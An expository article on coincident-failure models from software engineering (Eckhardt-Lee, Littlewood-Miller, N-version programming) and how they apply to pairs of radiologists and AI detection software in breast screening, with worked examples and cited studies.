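# Coincident-failure models from software engineering applied to human-AI pairs

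## Two-channel systems and the assumption of independent failure

Coincident-failure models give the probability that two or more parts doing the same job in a system will fail together. Software engineers developed them in the 1980s for safety systems that ran separately written programs side by side. The same mathematics applies when one part is a person and the other is a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules.

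Radiologists and detection software in breast screening are such a pair. For *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran commercial detection software on the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 15,356 women in Germany between August 2023 and February 2024, while radiologists read the same images without seeing its results. The screening found 115 cancers. An average radiologist caught 76.5% of them and missed 23.5%, while the software caught 88.7% and missed 11.3%. If they missed cancers independently, a radiologist and the software would both miss 2.7% (23.5% × 11.3%), or about 3 of the 115. One reader plus the software actually missed 4, or 3.5%.

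The difference between four and three is too small to mean much. But the 115 cancers include only those that at least one of two radiologists or the software flagged. Any cancer that all three missed is left out, and each one would add a joint miss.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) gives a fuller count. It covers 454 cancers in the second breast of women who had already had breast cancer, including cancers found only by ultrasound, MRI or another method. Radiologists reading mammograms, in some cases with ultrasound, missed 211 (46.5%), and software missed 183 (40.3%). If these failures were independent, both would have missed about 85 of the cancers (18.7%), but both missed 145.

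Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the software is equally likely to miss a cancer whether or not the radiologist missed it. Here, the software missed 69% of the cancers that the radiologists missed and 16% of the ones they caught.

### Channels, cases and profiles

A *channel* is either of the two parts of a system that judge each case, and it can be a program, a person or a trained model. A *case* is one item to be judged, such as a mammogram or a proposed code change. Software papers usually call a case a "demand". *Modelling software design diversity*, a survey of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), explains that a case for a nuclear reactor's protection system is a whole episode of temperatures, pressures and flow rates.

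A channel *fails* on a case when its judgement is wrong, and *joint failure* means that both channels are wrong on the same case. This definition of failure is harsher than everyday usage. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) model a mammogram reader who uses a computer aid and count any wrong decision as a failure, even if the image is misleading and nobody could have decided better.

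A channel can fail by clearing a woman who has cancer (a *miss*, or false negative) or by recalling one who doesn't (a *false alarm*, or false positive). The same equations describe both errors, but an analyst has to apply them separately because misses occur only among women with cancer and false alarms only among women without it. In the mammogram examples below, "failure" means a miss unless otherwise stated.

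The *case profile* is the set of probabilities with which different cases arrive in use. Given the same input in the same circumstances, a deterministic program does the same thing every time, so it either always fails on a particular case or never does. It has a failure probability because nobody knows which case will come next. That probability is the chance that the next case is one the program gets wrong, which is the sum of those cases' probabilities in the profile. If a program mishandles just two inputs, one of which arrives once in 1,000 cases and the other once in 4,000, its failure probability is 0.001 + 0.00025 = 0.00125. At a site where both inputs arrive ten times as often, the same program has a failure probability of 0.0125.

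A failure rate therefore depends on both the channel and the profile. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, but organisers of screening trials include a much higher proportion to keep the trials reasonably short. This changes the profile and, as Strigini and colleagues point out, may also change how the readers behave.

A person adds further uncertainty because the same radiologist may overlook a faint shadow on Friday and see it on Monday. A person's failure probability on a single case can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Many trained models, like the deterministic program, give the same result for the same input, though the result may change if the scanner digitises the same film slightly differently the second time.

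### One-out-of-two systems and adjudication

A *one-out-of-two system* works as long as at least one of its two channels works. The standard example, which Littlewood and colleagues use, is a reactor protection system whose two channels have their own sensors, computers and actuators. Either channel can order a shutdown on its own, so the system fails to respond to a dangerous state only if both miss it. *Adjudication* is the step that turns the two outputs into one decision. *Perfect adjudication* never discards a correct answer, so the system fails only when both channels fail.

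The reactor's wiring achieves this for misses but does the opposite for false alarms, because either channel can shut the plant down needlessly on its own. If each channel independently raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, the pair causes a needless shutdown in 9.75% of them.

Recalling every woman whom either channel flags would have the same drawback, so screening programmes use people as adjudicators. In the German study, a conference of two readers and a programme director reviewed each mammogram that a radiologist or the software had flagged. Adding the software to two radiologists led to 861 more cases for the conference, 149 more recalls and ten more detected cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the GEMINI study, in which software acting as an additional reader sent 1,345 cases to human arbitrators.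 They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

Arbitrators who dismiss about 96 of every 100 flags may sometimes dismiss a correct one, causing the system to miss a cancer that one channel had caught. With human adjudicators, the system's miss rate is therefore at least as high as the joint miss rate.

### Independence, conditional independence and covariance

Write H for the event that the person fails and M for the event that the model fails. The two failures are *independent* if

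P(H and M) = P(H) × P(M).

Under independence, the joint failure rate equals the product of the separate rates. Equivalently, knowing that one channel failed doesn't change the probability that the other failed. If a radiologist misses 20% of cancers and a model misses 12%, independence puts the joint miss rate at 2.4%. The *coincident-failure ratio*, which is the observed joint rate divided by the product, expresses the departure from independence. For the 454 cancers above, it is 1.7. Bishop (1995) calls the same ratio a dependency factor in *Review of Software Design Diversity*.

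*Conditional independence* is a claim about one case at a time. Once the case is fixed, knowing that one channel failed says nothing about whether the other did. Let h(x) be the person's failure probability on case x, and m(x) the model's. Then

P(H and M, given case x) = h(x) × m(x).

Suppose a radiologist misses the cancer on a particular film in 30% of readings, and a model misses it in 20% of scans. If they work separately, both miss it 6% of the time. Suppose instead that the radiologist sees the model's marks and is reassured when there are none, so that an unmarked film raises the radiologist's miss probability to 60%. Both then miss the cancer 12% of the time, and their failures are no longer conditionally independent given the film.

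What happens over the whole run of cases depends on how h(x) and m(x) vary from case to case. With conditional independence, the joint failure rate is the average of h(x) × m(x), weighted by the case profile. The average of a product is not in general the product of the averages. The difference between them is the *covariance*:

P(H and M) = P(H) × P(M) + cov(h, m).

On each case, a channel's failure probability lies some amount above or below that channel's own average. The covariance is the product of the two channels' differences, averaged over the profile. It is positive if the channels tend to be weak on the same cases and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. Strigini and colleagues use this same form for the probability that a reader and a computer aid both overlook a cancer.

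A made-up example shows how much can hang on this term. Let 80% of cancers be clear and 20% subtle, and let the radiologist miss 10% of the clear ones and 60% of the subtle ones, which makes 20% overall. Three models are on offer:

| Model | Misses, clear cancers | Misses, subtle cancers | Misses, all cancers | Joint misses with the radiologist | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
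| A | 5% | 40% | 12% | 5.2% | +0.028 |
| B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 2.4% | 0 |
| C | 15% | 0% | 12% | 1.2% | −0.012 |

A hospital that compared these models by overall miss rate would see no difference, but this radiologist and model A together miss more than four times as many cancers as the same radiologist and model C. Conditional independence holds in every row of the table because the channels never influence one another, but the failures are independent overall only with model B. Separate channels can still fail together more often than the product of their failure rates would predict, because some cases are harder than others.

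### N-version programming and what engineers hoped for

The idea that separate development would justify multiplying the failure probabilities comes from *N-version programming*. N teams each write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter compares their outputs. With three or more versions the majority wins, while with two a disagreement can trigger a safe action. Knight and Leveson (1986) list early uses in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control system, and on the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

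Engineers already protected hardware by duplication, since a spare part can take over when the first one wears out. But duplication doesn't protect against design mistakes. Every copy of a faulty program has the same fault, so an input that triggers it makes all the copies fail together, while programs with different code might have different faults.

Independent failure would also make high reliability easier to demonstrate. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 consecutive failure-free cases to be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 cases, and ten times as many for once in 10,000. By the same rule, once in a million would take about 4.6 million. But if two versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, the pair fails once in a million, and a few thousand tests of each version would be enough to show this.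 Some advocates argued that the individual versions could then be less reliable. Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that hobbyist programmers could supply them by mail order.

Bishop separates two assumptions in this reasoning. The weaker one is that separate teams will make different mistakes, which keeps coincident failures rare. The much stronger one is that the failures are independent, and only this justifies multiplying the failure rates to get the joint rate. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the technique, inferred the second from the first in a single sentence. He wrote that versions written independently are "not likely to contain the same errors", and so errors in their results are "uncorrelated". Knight and Leveson quote this in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and object that "not likely" has no number attached and cannot be tested,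 whereas a lack of correlation is a definite statistical property that a test can reject. Their own experiment, with 27 programs, did reject it.

The word "independent" was used in two senses. Independence of process means that the teams did not communicate, which a project manager can arrange. Independence of failures concerns how often the finished products go wrong on the same case, and it does not follow from independence of process.

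People noticed coincident failures long before software existed. In 1834 the Edinburgh Review printed *The Calculating Engine*, an article about Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine. *Automatic Computation* attributes the article to Dionysius Lardner. It recommends checking a calculation by giving it to separate "computers", who were then people who did sums for a living, preferably using different methods. The article calls this the surest check, but reports that the computers often arrive at the same wrong answer. Two of them worked out the position of the star χ Cephei for a catalogue and agreed in every figure, and an examiner passed the result. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error, recalculated the position, and at first got the same wrong number.

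In a letter about his machine, Babbage described another cause of shared errors. Human computers who rely on the same faulty tables will repeat the tables' errors, even if they work separately. Similarly, if a radiologist and a model read the same mammogram and the image leaves out the part of the breast where the tumour is, neither can find it.

### Two arrangements of a person and a model

A person and a model can share the work in two ways, which require different mathematics. In one, both judge separately and a rule or an adjudicator combines the results, as with the German radiologists' first readings. Conditional independence is then a reasonable starting assumption, and the covariance formula applies.

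In the other arrangement, the person sees the model's output before deciding. Lehnen and colleagues contrast their own design with a Swedish trial called MASAI, in which software sorted mammograms by risk, sent the riskier ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists decision support. Here the person's decision is the system's decision, so the system fails if the model correctly marks a cancer and the radiologist dismisses the mark. The person's probability of failure on a given film depends on what the model did with that film, as in the example of the reassuring unmarked image.

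Real procedures can fall between the two. The computer aid that Strigini and colleagues studied was meant for readers who first examined the films alone, then looked at its prompts and reviewed their judgement. In principle, this keeps the search for suspicious features separate. The researchers doubted that readers would stick to it, since nothing in the clinic necessarily stopped them from looking at the prompts straight away, perhaps without realising. In the German study, radiologists did their first reading without the software's results but had access to them in the consensus conference, so the study's recall figures come from people who could see what the software had flagged.

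## The Eckhardt-Lee model: why separately built channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often two programs fail together when both come from the same development process. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, which was interested in flight control, and they worried about engineers borrowing from hardware the assumption that failures are independent. They proved that even if two teams have no contact, their programs will on average fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and in practice almost always more often.

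### A random case and a random program

The model has two sources of chance. The first is the case profile, which assigns probability Q(x) to each case x. The second is the writing of the program, because nobody knows in advance exactly which program a team will produce. Eckhardt and Lee therefore imagine a population of programs that people might write to a given specification (the document stating what the program has to do), and they treat each finished program as a random draw from that population.

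Some programs in this population are correct and others contain faults, and some are more likely to be written than others. Littlewood and colleagues call this an unusual idea and accept that nobody could list the population or know its probabilities, but the derivation doesn't need their values.

The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn at random from the population fails on case x. If 1,000 teams each wrote a program to the same specification and 30 of the programs failed on case x, θ(x) would be about 0.03. Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors".

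Averaging θ(x) over the case profile gives the probability that a random program fails on a random case:

E[θ] = Σ Q(x) × θ(x).

### From one case to all cases

Now let two teams write a program each, without contact. In the model this means two independent draws from the population. On any fixed case x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and the two failures are conditionally independent, so

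P(both fail, given case x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

Conditional independence is an optimistic assumption. Littlewood and colleagues remark that even supporters of N-version programming might regard it as an ideal that no real project reaches.

The next case is unknown, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over the profile:

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) × θ(x)² = E[θ²].

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result for two programs:

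P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (E[θ])², which leaves out the variance of θ. This variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, and the covariance term reduces to it when both channels have the same difficulty function. Unlike a covariance, a variance can't be negative, so assuming independence can make the pair look better than it is but never worse.

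The two figures agree only if the variance is zero, meaning that every case that can arise is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Difficulty varies even if all the programs handle most inputs correctly and a small percentage of them fail on a few inputs. They also pointed out that anyone who uses the independence formula implicitly assumes constant difficulty.

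They illustrated the result with coins. Two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. Someone picks one of the conditions at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. Neither coin affects the other, and the excess arises because they share the condition, just as two programs share the case.

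### What one failure says about the case

Dividing the joint failure rate by E[θ] gives the probability that the second program fails once the first has failed:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

The extra term arises because the first program's failure on an unknown case is evidence that the case is hard, so the second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. For someone who already knows which case it is, the first failure doesn't change the second program's chance of failing.

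The coincident-failure ratio follows in the same way:

P(both fail) / (E[θ])² = 1 + Var(θ) / (E[θ])².

The ratio depends on how much difficulty varies relative to its average, so it can be very large even when failures are rare. Suppose 99% of cases never cause a failure, and 5% of programs fail on each of the remaining 1%. The average program then fails on 0.05% of cases, and the ratio is 100. The ratio would still be 100 if 50% of programs failed on each hard case, because in this simple pattern it always equals one divided by the share of cases that are hard.

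Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty functions, so they assumed one they thought reasonable. On about 99% of cases, no program fails. On the rest, between 1% and 10% of programs fail, and harder cases are rarer. The average program fails about twice in 10,000 cases. By the variance formula, two of these programs fail together about six times in a million, roughly 145 times as often as independence predicts, even though no more than a tenth of the programs fail on any one case.

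Eckhardt and Lee also used these figures to calculate how many versions a majority-vote system would need to fail less than once in a billion cases. The formula that assumes independent failures gives five versions, and their model gives 17.

### Five cases and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues made up an example small enough to check by hand. There are only five possible cases and four possible programs:

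| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the case arrives | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (a team writes it with probability 0.1) | correct | fails | correct | fails | correct |
| Program 2 (0.2) | correct | correct | fails | fails | correct |
| Program 3 (0.4) | correct | correct | fails | fails | correct |
| Program 4 (0.3) | correct | correct | correct | correct | fails |
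| Difficulty, θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The difficulty of a case is the sum of the probabilities of the programs that fail on it. For example, programs 1, 2 and 3 fail on case 4, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Weighting the difficulties by how often the cases arrive gives an average failure probability of 0.0058 for one program. Weighting their squares in the same way gives a probability of 0.0037 that two programs both fail. If the programs failed independently, that probability would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, so the pair fails together about 110 times as often as it would under independence.

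The conditional form shows where the factor of 110 comes from. Suppose one program has just failed and nobody knows on which case. The chance that it was case 4 is 54%, and the chance that it was case 3 is 41%, although together these cases make up less than 1% of arrivals. Most programs fail on both, so the chance that the second program has failed too is 64%, compared with 0.58% when nothing is known about the case.

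The pair still fails less often than one program, 0.37% of the time instead of 0.58%. For any difficulty function, a one-out-of-two pair is never worse on average than a single program from the same population, because θ(x) is a probability and its square can't be larger than θ(x).

Majority voting has no such guarantee. If more than half the population fails on a case, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell slightly with more. In another, 60% of programs failed on the same small set of inputs, and any voting system was less reliable than a single program.

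### Average pairs and actual pairs

The figure of 0.0037 is an average over all the pairs that two teams might write, and no actual pair in this example has that joint failure rate. With probability 0.42, one team writes program 4 and the other writes something else, and their programs never fail together. With probability 0.36, each team writes program 2 or program 3. These two programs fail on exactly the same cases, so the pair fails as often as either program alone, which is 0.85% of the time and more often than the average single program.

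Eckhardt and Lee acknowledged that two particular programs may well fail on entirely different inputs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove that a coin is biased. The theorem helps someone decide whether to commission two programs. Littlewood and colleagues insist that once the programs exist, somebody still has to evaluate that particular pair.

The average can also understate the benefit of a second version. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical project in which a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but lowers the upper bound an assessor could give with 99% confidence tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This could happen if the good programs all share the same few faults while the additional faults in the bad programs are scattered over different cases. The second version would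 then help an unlucky project much more than a typical one.

A harder problem is that θ(x) is nearly always unknown. Measuring it for a single case takes many separately written programs, and a two-channel project has only two. If θ(x) is 0.01, an engineer would need 100 programs to expect one failure on that case. So the model shows that the independence figure is too optimistic, but engineers can't use it to calculate by how much for a new system.

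In the model, difficulty depends on the process that produces the programs as well as on features of the case, such as the faintness of a shadow on a film. Suppose that better training changes what teams write, so that program 4 now appears with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The difficulty of case 4 drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and case 5 becomes the hardest, at 0.7, although the cases themselves have not changed. Teams that work by different methods may therefore have different difficulty functions, which is the situation the Littlewood-Miller model covers.

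### When the teams share their tests

The derivation assumes that nothing links the two programs once the case is fixed. Ordinary engineering practice can break this assumption even if the programmers never meet. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) looked at what happens when both programs go through the same test suite, a set of trial cases used to find and repair faults.

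Suppose 60% of programs fail on a certain case before testing, and half of all possible test suites would expose the faults responsible. If engineers test two programs with separate, randomly chosen suites, each program still has a 30% chance of failing on the case, and both fail with probability 9%. If the two programs share a suite, half the time the engineers repair both and half the time they repair neither. Both then fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6² = 18%, twice as high, although each program alone still has a 30% chance of failing.

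When two programs share a test suite, Popov and Littlewood's general formula gives the probability that both fail on a fixed case as the square of the average difficulty after testing, plus a variance that measures how much that difficulty depends on the choice of suite. So even the Eckhardt-Lee figure is too optimistic on average for such programs.

Merging the two test suites can still be the better choice when tests are hard to devise but easy to run. Running the merged suite on both programs makes them more alike, but it also removes more faults from each, and Popov and Littlewood expect the pair to be more reliable as a result.

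They suggest that the same mathematics could describe other links between teams. If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and the managers send a clarification to every team, this is like running one test on all the programs. A wrong clarification puts the same fault into all of them.

### A measured difficulty function

One way to measure θ(x) is to find a problem that thousands of people have already written programs to solve. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, reprints a 2004 study with Julian Bentley and Peter Bishop that used programs from the Online Judge, a contest website run by the University of Valladolid. Anyone can submit a program to the site, which automatically reports whether it is correct.

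Bentley and colleagues chose a simple problem from school physics. Given a velocity between −100 and 100 and a time between 0 and 200, both whole numbers, the program had to calculate a displacement. They ran every program on all 40,401 combinations of velocity and time, and analyzed the first program each author submitted (2,529 programs) separately from the last (2,666).

Of the first submissions, 1,928 had no known fault. The rest failed in 49 different patterns, some of them very intricate for such a simple task, but four patterns accounted for most of the faulty programs:

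- 201 programs failed on every input, for a variety of reasons.
- 189 failed whenever the velocity was negative. The website carried two versions of the specification. One asked for a displacement, which can be negative, and the other for a distance, which can't.
- 90 handled only the first line of input correctly, because their authors had left out the loop that reads the others.
- 27 failed on 99% of inputs, probably because of a mistake in declaring a variable.

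Adding up these patterns, weighted by how many programs showed each one, gave a difficulty function that can be drawn as a surface over velocity and time. It was almost flat on each side of a single step, where velocity changes sign. It dipped where velocity or time was zero, since a wrong formula often gives the right answer there. Bentley and colleagues then calculated the joint failure rate of a random pair, treating all inputs as equally likely. They did this with and without the programs that calculated a distance, since those authors may simply have read the other specification:

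| Programs | One program fails | Both fail | Independence predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First submissions | 0.186 | 0.0361 | 0.0347 |
| First submissions, without the distance programs | 0.161 | 0.0260 | 0.0260 |
| Last submissions | 0.064 | 0.0042 | 0.0041 |
| Last submissions, without the distance programs | 0.058 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

The largest coincident-failure ratio is only 1.04, and the step accounts for nearly all of the excess over 1. The distance programs made up 7.5% of first submissions and failed on about half the inputs. A step of 0.075 across half the inputs has a variance of about 0.0014, the difference between 0.0361 and 0.0347.

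This result is very close to independence, but it poorly supports multiplying failure rates in a safety system. The surface is flat largely because about one in eight of the first submissions failed on all or nearly all inputs. These programs raise the difficulty of every case by about the same amount, and no engineer would put one into service. If only the 1,928 programs with no known fault and the 189 that calculated a distance remained, the average failure rate would fall from 0.186 to 0.044, but the coincident-failure ratio would rise from 1.04 to about 2.

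Bentley and colleagues acknowledged that many of the programmers were probably students or amateurs, that nobody could rule out copying, and that a program this small can't contain the faults that arise when engineers join large components together.

In later work on some sixty contest problems, van der Meulen found that unreliable programs failed almost independently, but the more reliable the programs were, the more their failures coincided. A pair of reliable programs still failed, on average, about a hundred times less often than a single one.

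## The Littlewood-Miller model: channels built by different methods

The Eckhardt-Lee model assumes that both teams work the same way, so one difficulty function describes both. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) drops this assumption and gives each team its own difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller found that two programs built by different methods could in theory fail together less often than independence predicts.

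Littlewood and Miller defined a method, which they called a "methodology", as all the constraints under which a team works, such as its programming language and its way of testing. Each method makes some programs more likely and others less likely or impossible. *Forced diversity* means giving the teams different methods so that they find different cases hard. Airbus did this for the flight control software of its A320.

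### Two difficulty functions

Let θA(x) be the probability that a random program built by method A fails on case x, and θB(x) the same for method B. If the teams have no contact, their failures on a fixed case are conditionally independent:

P(both fail, given case x) = θA(x) × θB(x).

The joint failure rate is the average of this product over the case profile, E[θA × θB], which splits up as before:

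P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

If both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, as in the Eckhardt-Lee result. If they use different methods, the covariance can be negative, because method A may do worse than its average on the cases where method B does better than its own.

In the following made-up example, half of all cases are type 1 and half are type 2. The failure rates are far too high for a safety system, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

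| Method | Fails on type 1 | Fails on type 2 | Fails overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| D | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| E | 50% | 0% | 25% |

An AB pair has one program built by method A and one built by method B. Four of the possible pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Both fail | Independence predicts | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
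| AA | 5% | 4% | +0.01 |
| AB | 3% | 4% | −0.01 |
| AC | 6% | 8% | −0.02 |
| DE | 0% | 6.25% | −0.0625 |

The D and E programs each fail on a quarter of all cases but never on the same case. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that the average joint failure rate is zero only if, for every case that can arise, at least one of the two methods never produces a program that fails on it.

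The covariance is exactly zero if every case is equally hard for one method, however much difficulty varies for the other. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, credit this result to Littlewood and Miller. An engineer can therefore justify multiplying the failure rates by showing that difficulty is constant for at least one channel.

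### Choosing between AA, BB and AB

A short proof compares a mixed pair with the two pairs that use a single method. The square of a difference can't be negative, so

0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2 × E[θA × θB].

The three terms on the right contain the joint failure rates of an AA pair, a BB pair and an AB pair. Rearranging gives

P(AB pair fails) ≤ ½ × [P(AA pair fails) + P(BB pair fails)].

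Salako's *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (2012) credits the first proof to Lorenzo Strigini and applies the result to someone with no reason to prefer AA to BB. Choosing between the two by coin toss would give, on average, the right-hand side of the inequality, and an AB pair is at least as good.

The gain over the coin toss is half the average squared difference between the difficulty functions. Methods A and B differ by 0.2 on every case, so the squared difference is 0.04 and the gain is 0.02, or 2 percentage points. This is the difference between the 5% joint failure rate of AA or BB and the 3% rate of AB.

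Littlewood and Miller had already proved that if AA and BB pairs fail equally often, an AB pair is no worse than either. It isn't enough for single programs to be equally reliable, so Littlewood and colleagues overstated the result when they wrote that forced diversity always improves on the Eckhardt-Lee figure if the reliability of single programs stays the same. Suppose one method fails on 15% of type 1 cases and 25% of type 2, and another fails on 5% and 35%. Both fail on 20% of cases overall, but two programs from the first method fail together 4.25% of the time, and a mixed pair does so 4.75% of the time. The first method's difficulty varies less between the two types, so its programs have less tendency to fail together. Salako and Strigini later acknowledged that forcing diversity does not by itself guarantee an improvement on the Eckhardt-Lee figure.

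A mixed pair can also lose because the second method is not good enough. In the first table, method C does relatively well on the cases where method A fails most often, and their covariance is negative. But method C fails on 60% of type 1 cases, so often that an AC pair fails more than an AA pair (6% against 5%). Salako shows that if one method is at least as good as the other on every case, no mixed pair can beat two programs built by the better method.

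The opposite can happen too. Methods D and E are each less reliable than A or B, but a DE pair is better than any pair built from A and B. An engineer who started with the most reliable method and then looked for a good partner would never find this pair. Littlewood and colleagues describe both situations and add that engineers usually lack the statistical knowledge to predict which one a project faces.

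Engineers' knowledge of a method is mostly about which mistakes people tend to make when using it, but the difficulty function depends on how often those mistakes cause failures in use, which is much harder to find out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, also warn that the benefits of several differences may not add up. If different algorithms already give two teams different problems to solve, also imposing different design methods may add nothing and may force one team to use inferior or unfamiliar techniques. They consider keeping the teams separate the most important measure, with further differences added where they are cheap and have no obvious drawback.

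### More than two channels

For systems that work as long as at least one channel works, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, it is best to use all the available methods and spread them as evenly as possible across the channels. With five channels and three methods, A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC.

Suppose cases fall into three equally common types, and each method has a different weak type. Each method fails on half the cases of its weak type and a tenth of the cases of the other two types. All five channels then fail together about two and a half times as often with AAABC as with AABBC, because the third A channel adds little protection on the cases where the first two are already weak.

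With majority voting, however, Littlewood and colleagues report that three programs built by different but equally reliable methods can make a worse two-out-of-three system than three programs built by one method, which can in turn be worse than three copies of one program. For example, suppose that 3% of cases are hard and split equally into types 1, 2 and 3. Programs built by the first method fail on 90% of the cases of types 1 and 2, those built by the second on 90% of types 2 and 3, and those built by the third on 90% of types 1 and 3. They never fail on other cases, so every method has an average failure rate of 1.8%.

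| Three channels | At least two fail | All three fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of one program | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| Three programs built by one method | 1.94% | 1.46% |
| One program built by each method | 2.43% | 0% |

When the three channels use different methods, one always gets a hard case right, but the other two usually outvote it. When all three use the same method, they tend to fail on the same two types and get the third type right. The mixed design is therefore best for a system that needs only one working channel and worst for one that takes a vote. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best two-out-of-three design without relying on conditions that nobody could check in practice.

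### Looking for a negative correlation

Littlewood and Miller also used data from two experiments to calculate correlations between difficulty functions. A correlation has the same sign as the covariance. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in an experiment by Knight and Ammann on error seeding (deliberately planting faults in programs).

Littlewood and colleagues call the second example rather contrived, though it shows that a negative correlation is possible. Establishing that correlation took 13 programs built by one method and 29 built by the other, far more than a real project has. If an engineer could be sure the covariance was negative, the product of the two failure rates would be a safe upper limit for the average joint failure rate, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that assumption for a real system.

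### Two known programs

These covariances describe programs that nobody has written yet. Once two deterministic programs exist, the failure probability of each on a given case is either 0 or 1. Let ωA(x) be 1 if the first program fails on case x and 0 if it doesn't, and define ωB(x) in the same way for the second. If PA and PB are their failure rates, then

P(both fail) = PA × PB + Cov(ωA, ωB).

The formula has the same form, but only the next case is random, so the covariance is now taken over cases alone, for this particular pair.

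Programs 1 and 3 in the earlier five-case example fail on 0.55% and 0.85% of cases. Both fail on case 4, which arrives 0.45% of the time, so they fail together almost 100 times as often as independence predicts. Programs 3 and 4 never fail together, so their covariance is slightly negative. If the teams worked separately, the covariance in the Littlewood-Miller formula is the average of these covariances over all the pairs the teams might have written, weighted by each pair's probability. A project could get a pair with a positive covariance even if the average is negative.

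Salako rewrites the covariance of two known programs in a form that helps to explain why negative values are rare:

Cov(ωA, ωB) = P(both fail) × P(neither fails) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails).

Suppose each of two programs fails in one case in 1,000. The product of their failure probabilities is one in a million, so their covariance is negative only if they fail together in fewer than about one case in a million. A single shared fault that makes both fail in one case in 100,000 would make the covariance positive. Two reliable programs that ever fail together are therefore likely to have a positive covariance. Salako suggests that this may be why, among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, no pair that sometimes failed together had a negative correlation.

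### Hardware and different sensors

The mathematics also applies to channels that aren't programs. Hughes used a similar model for hardware in 1987, and in 1996 Littlewood extended the two software models to failures shared by channels in systems without software. Littlewood and colleagues explain that operating conditions then take the place of cases. Some conditions stress the equipment more than others. The components fail independently under any given condition, but across all conditions they tend to fail together, because a condition that stresses one component often stresses the other.

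Bishop and colleagues applied the model to a nuclear reactor's protection system with software in only one of its two channels. Engineers could sort the dangerous situations into fewer than 20 types and estimate how often the hardware would fail on each. They had only an overall failure rate for the software. In the worst case, the software's failures are concentrated on the types of situation where the other channel's hardware is most likely to fail.

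Suppose the software fails once in 1,000 cases. The other channel fails on 1% of a rare type, which makes up 5% of cases, and on 0.1% of the rest. If the two failed independently, they would fail together about 1.5 times in a million cases. If all the software's failures were on the rare type, they would fail together 10 times in a million. This upper limit can be calculated without knowing the software's difficulty function, but it assumes that all cases of the same type are equally hard for a given channel.

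Engineers often also give the channels different jobs, an approach called *functional diversity*. One channel might shut a reactor down when the temperature is too high and the other when the pressure is too high. The same physical fault is then less likely to disable the sensors of both. Littlewood and colleagues warn that functional diversity gives no such assurance about mistakes in the programs that process the readings. For example, both programs may have to deal with a sensor that stops responding, and both teams may get this wrong. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat functional diversity as one more kind of forced diversity, and they want positive evidence for any claim that the failures have a low correlation. Littlewood and Strigini advise engineers to check whether channels with very different overall designs have ended up with features in common.

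### Teams that influence each other

Like Eckhardt and Lee, Littlewood and Miller assumed that the teams have no contact and that nothing uncertain affects both. Salako extended the model to projects where these assumptions don't hold, first in his 2012 thesis and then in his paper with Strigini. A *common influence* is anything that affects both teams and could have turned out differently, such as a change to the specification or the choice of tests.

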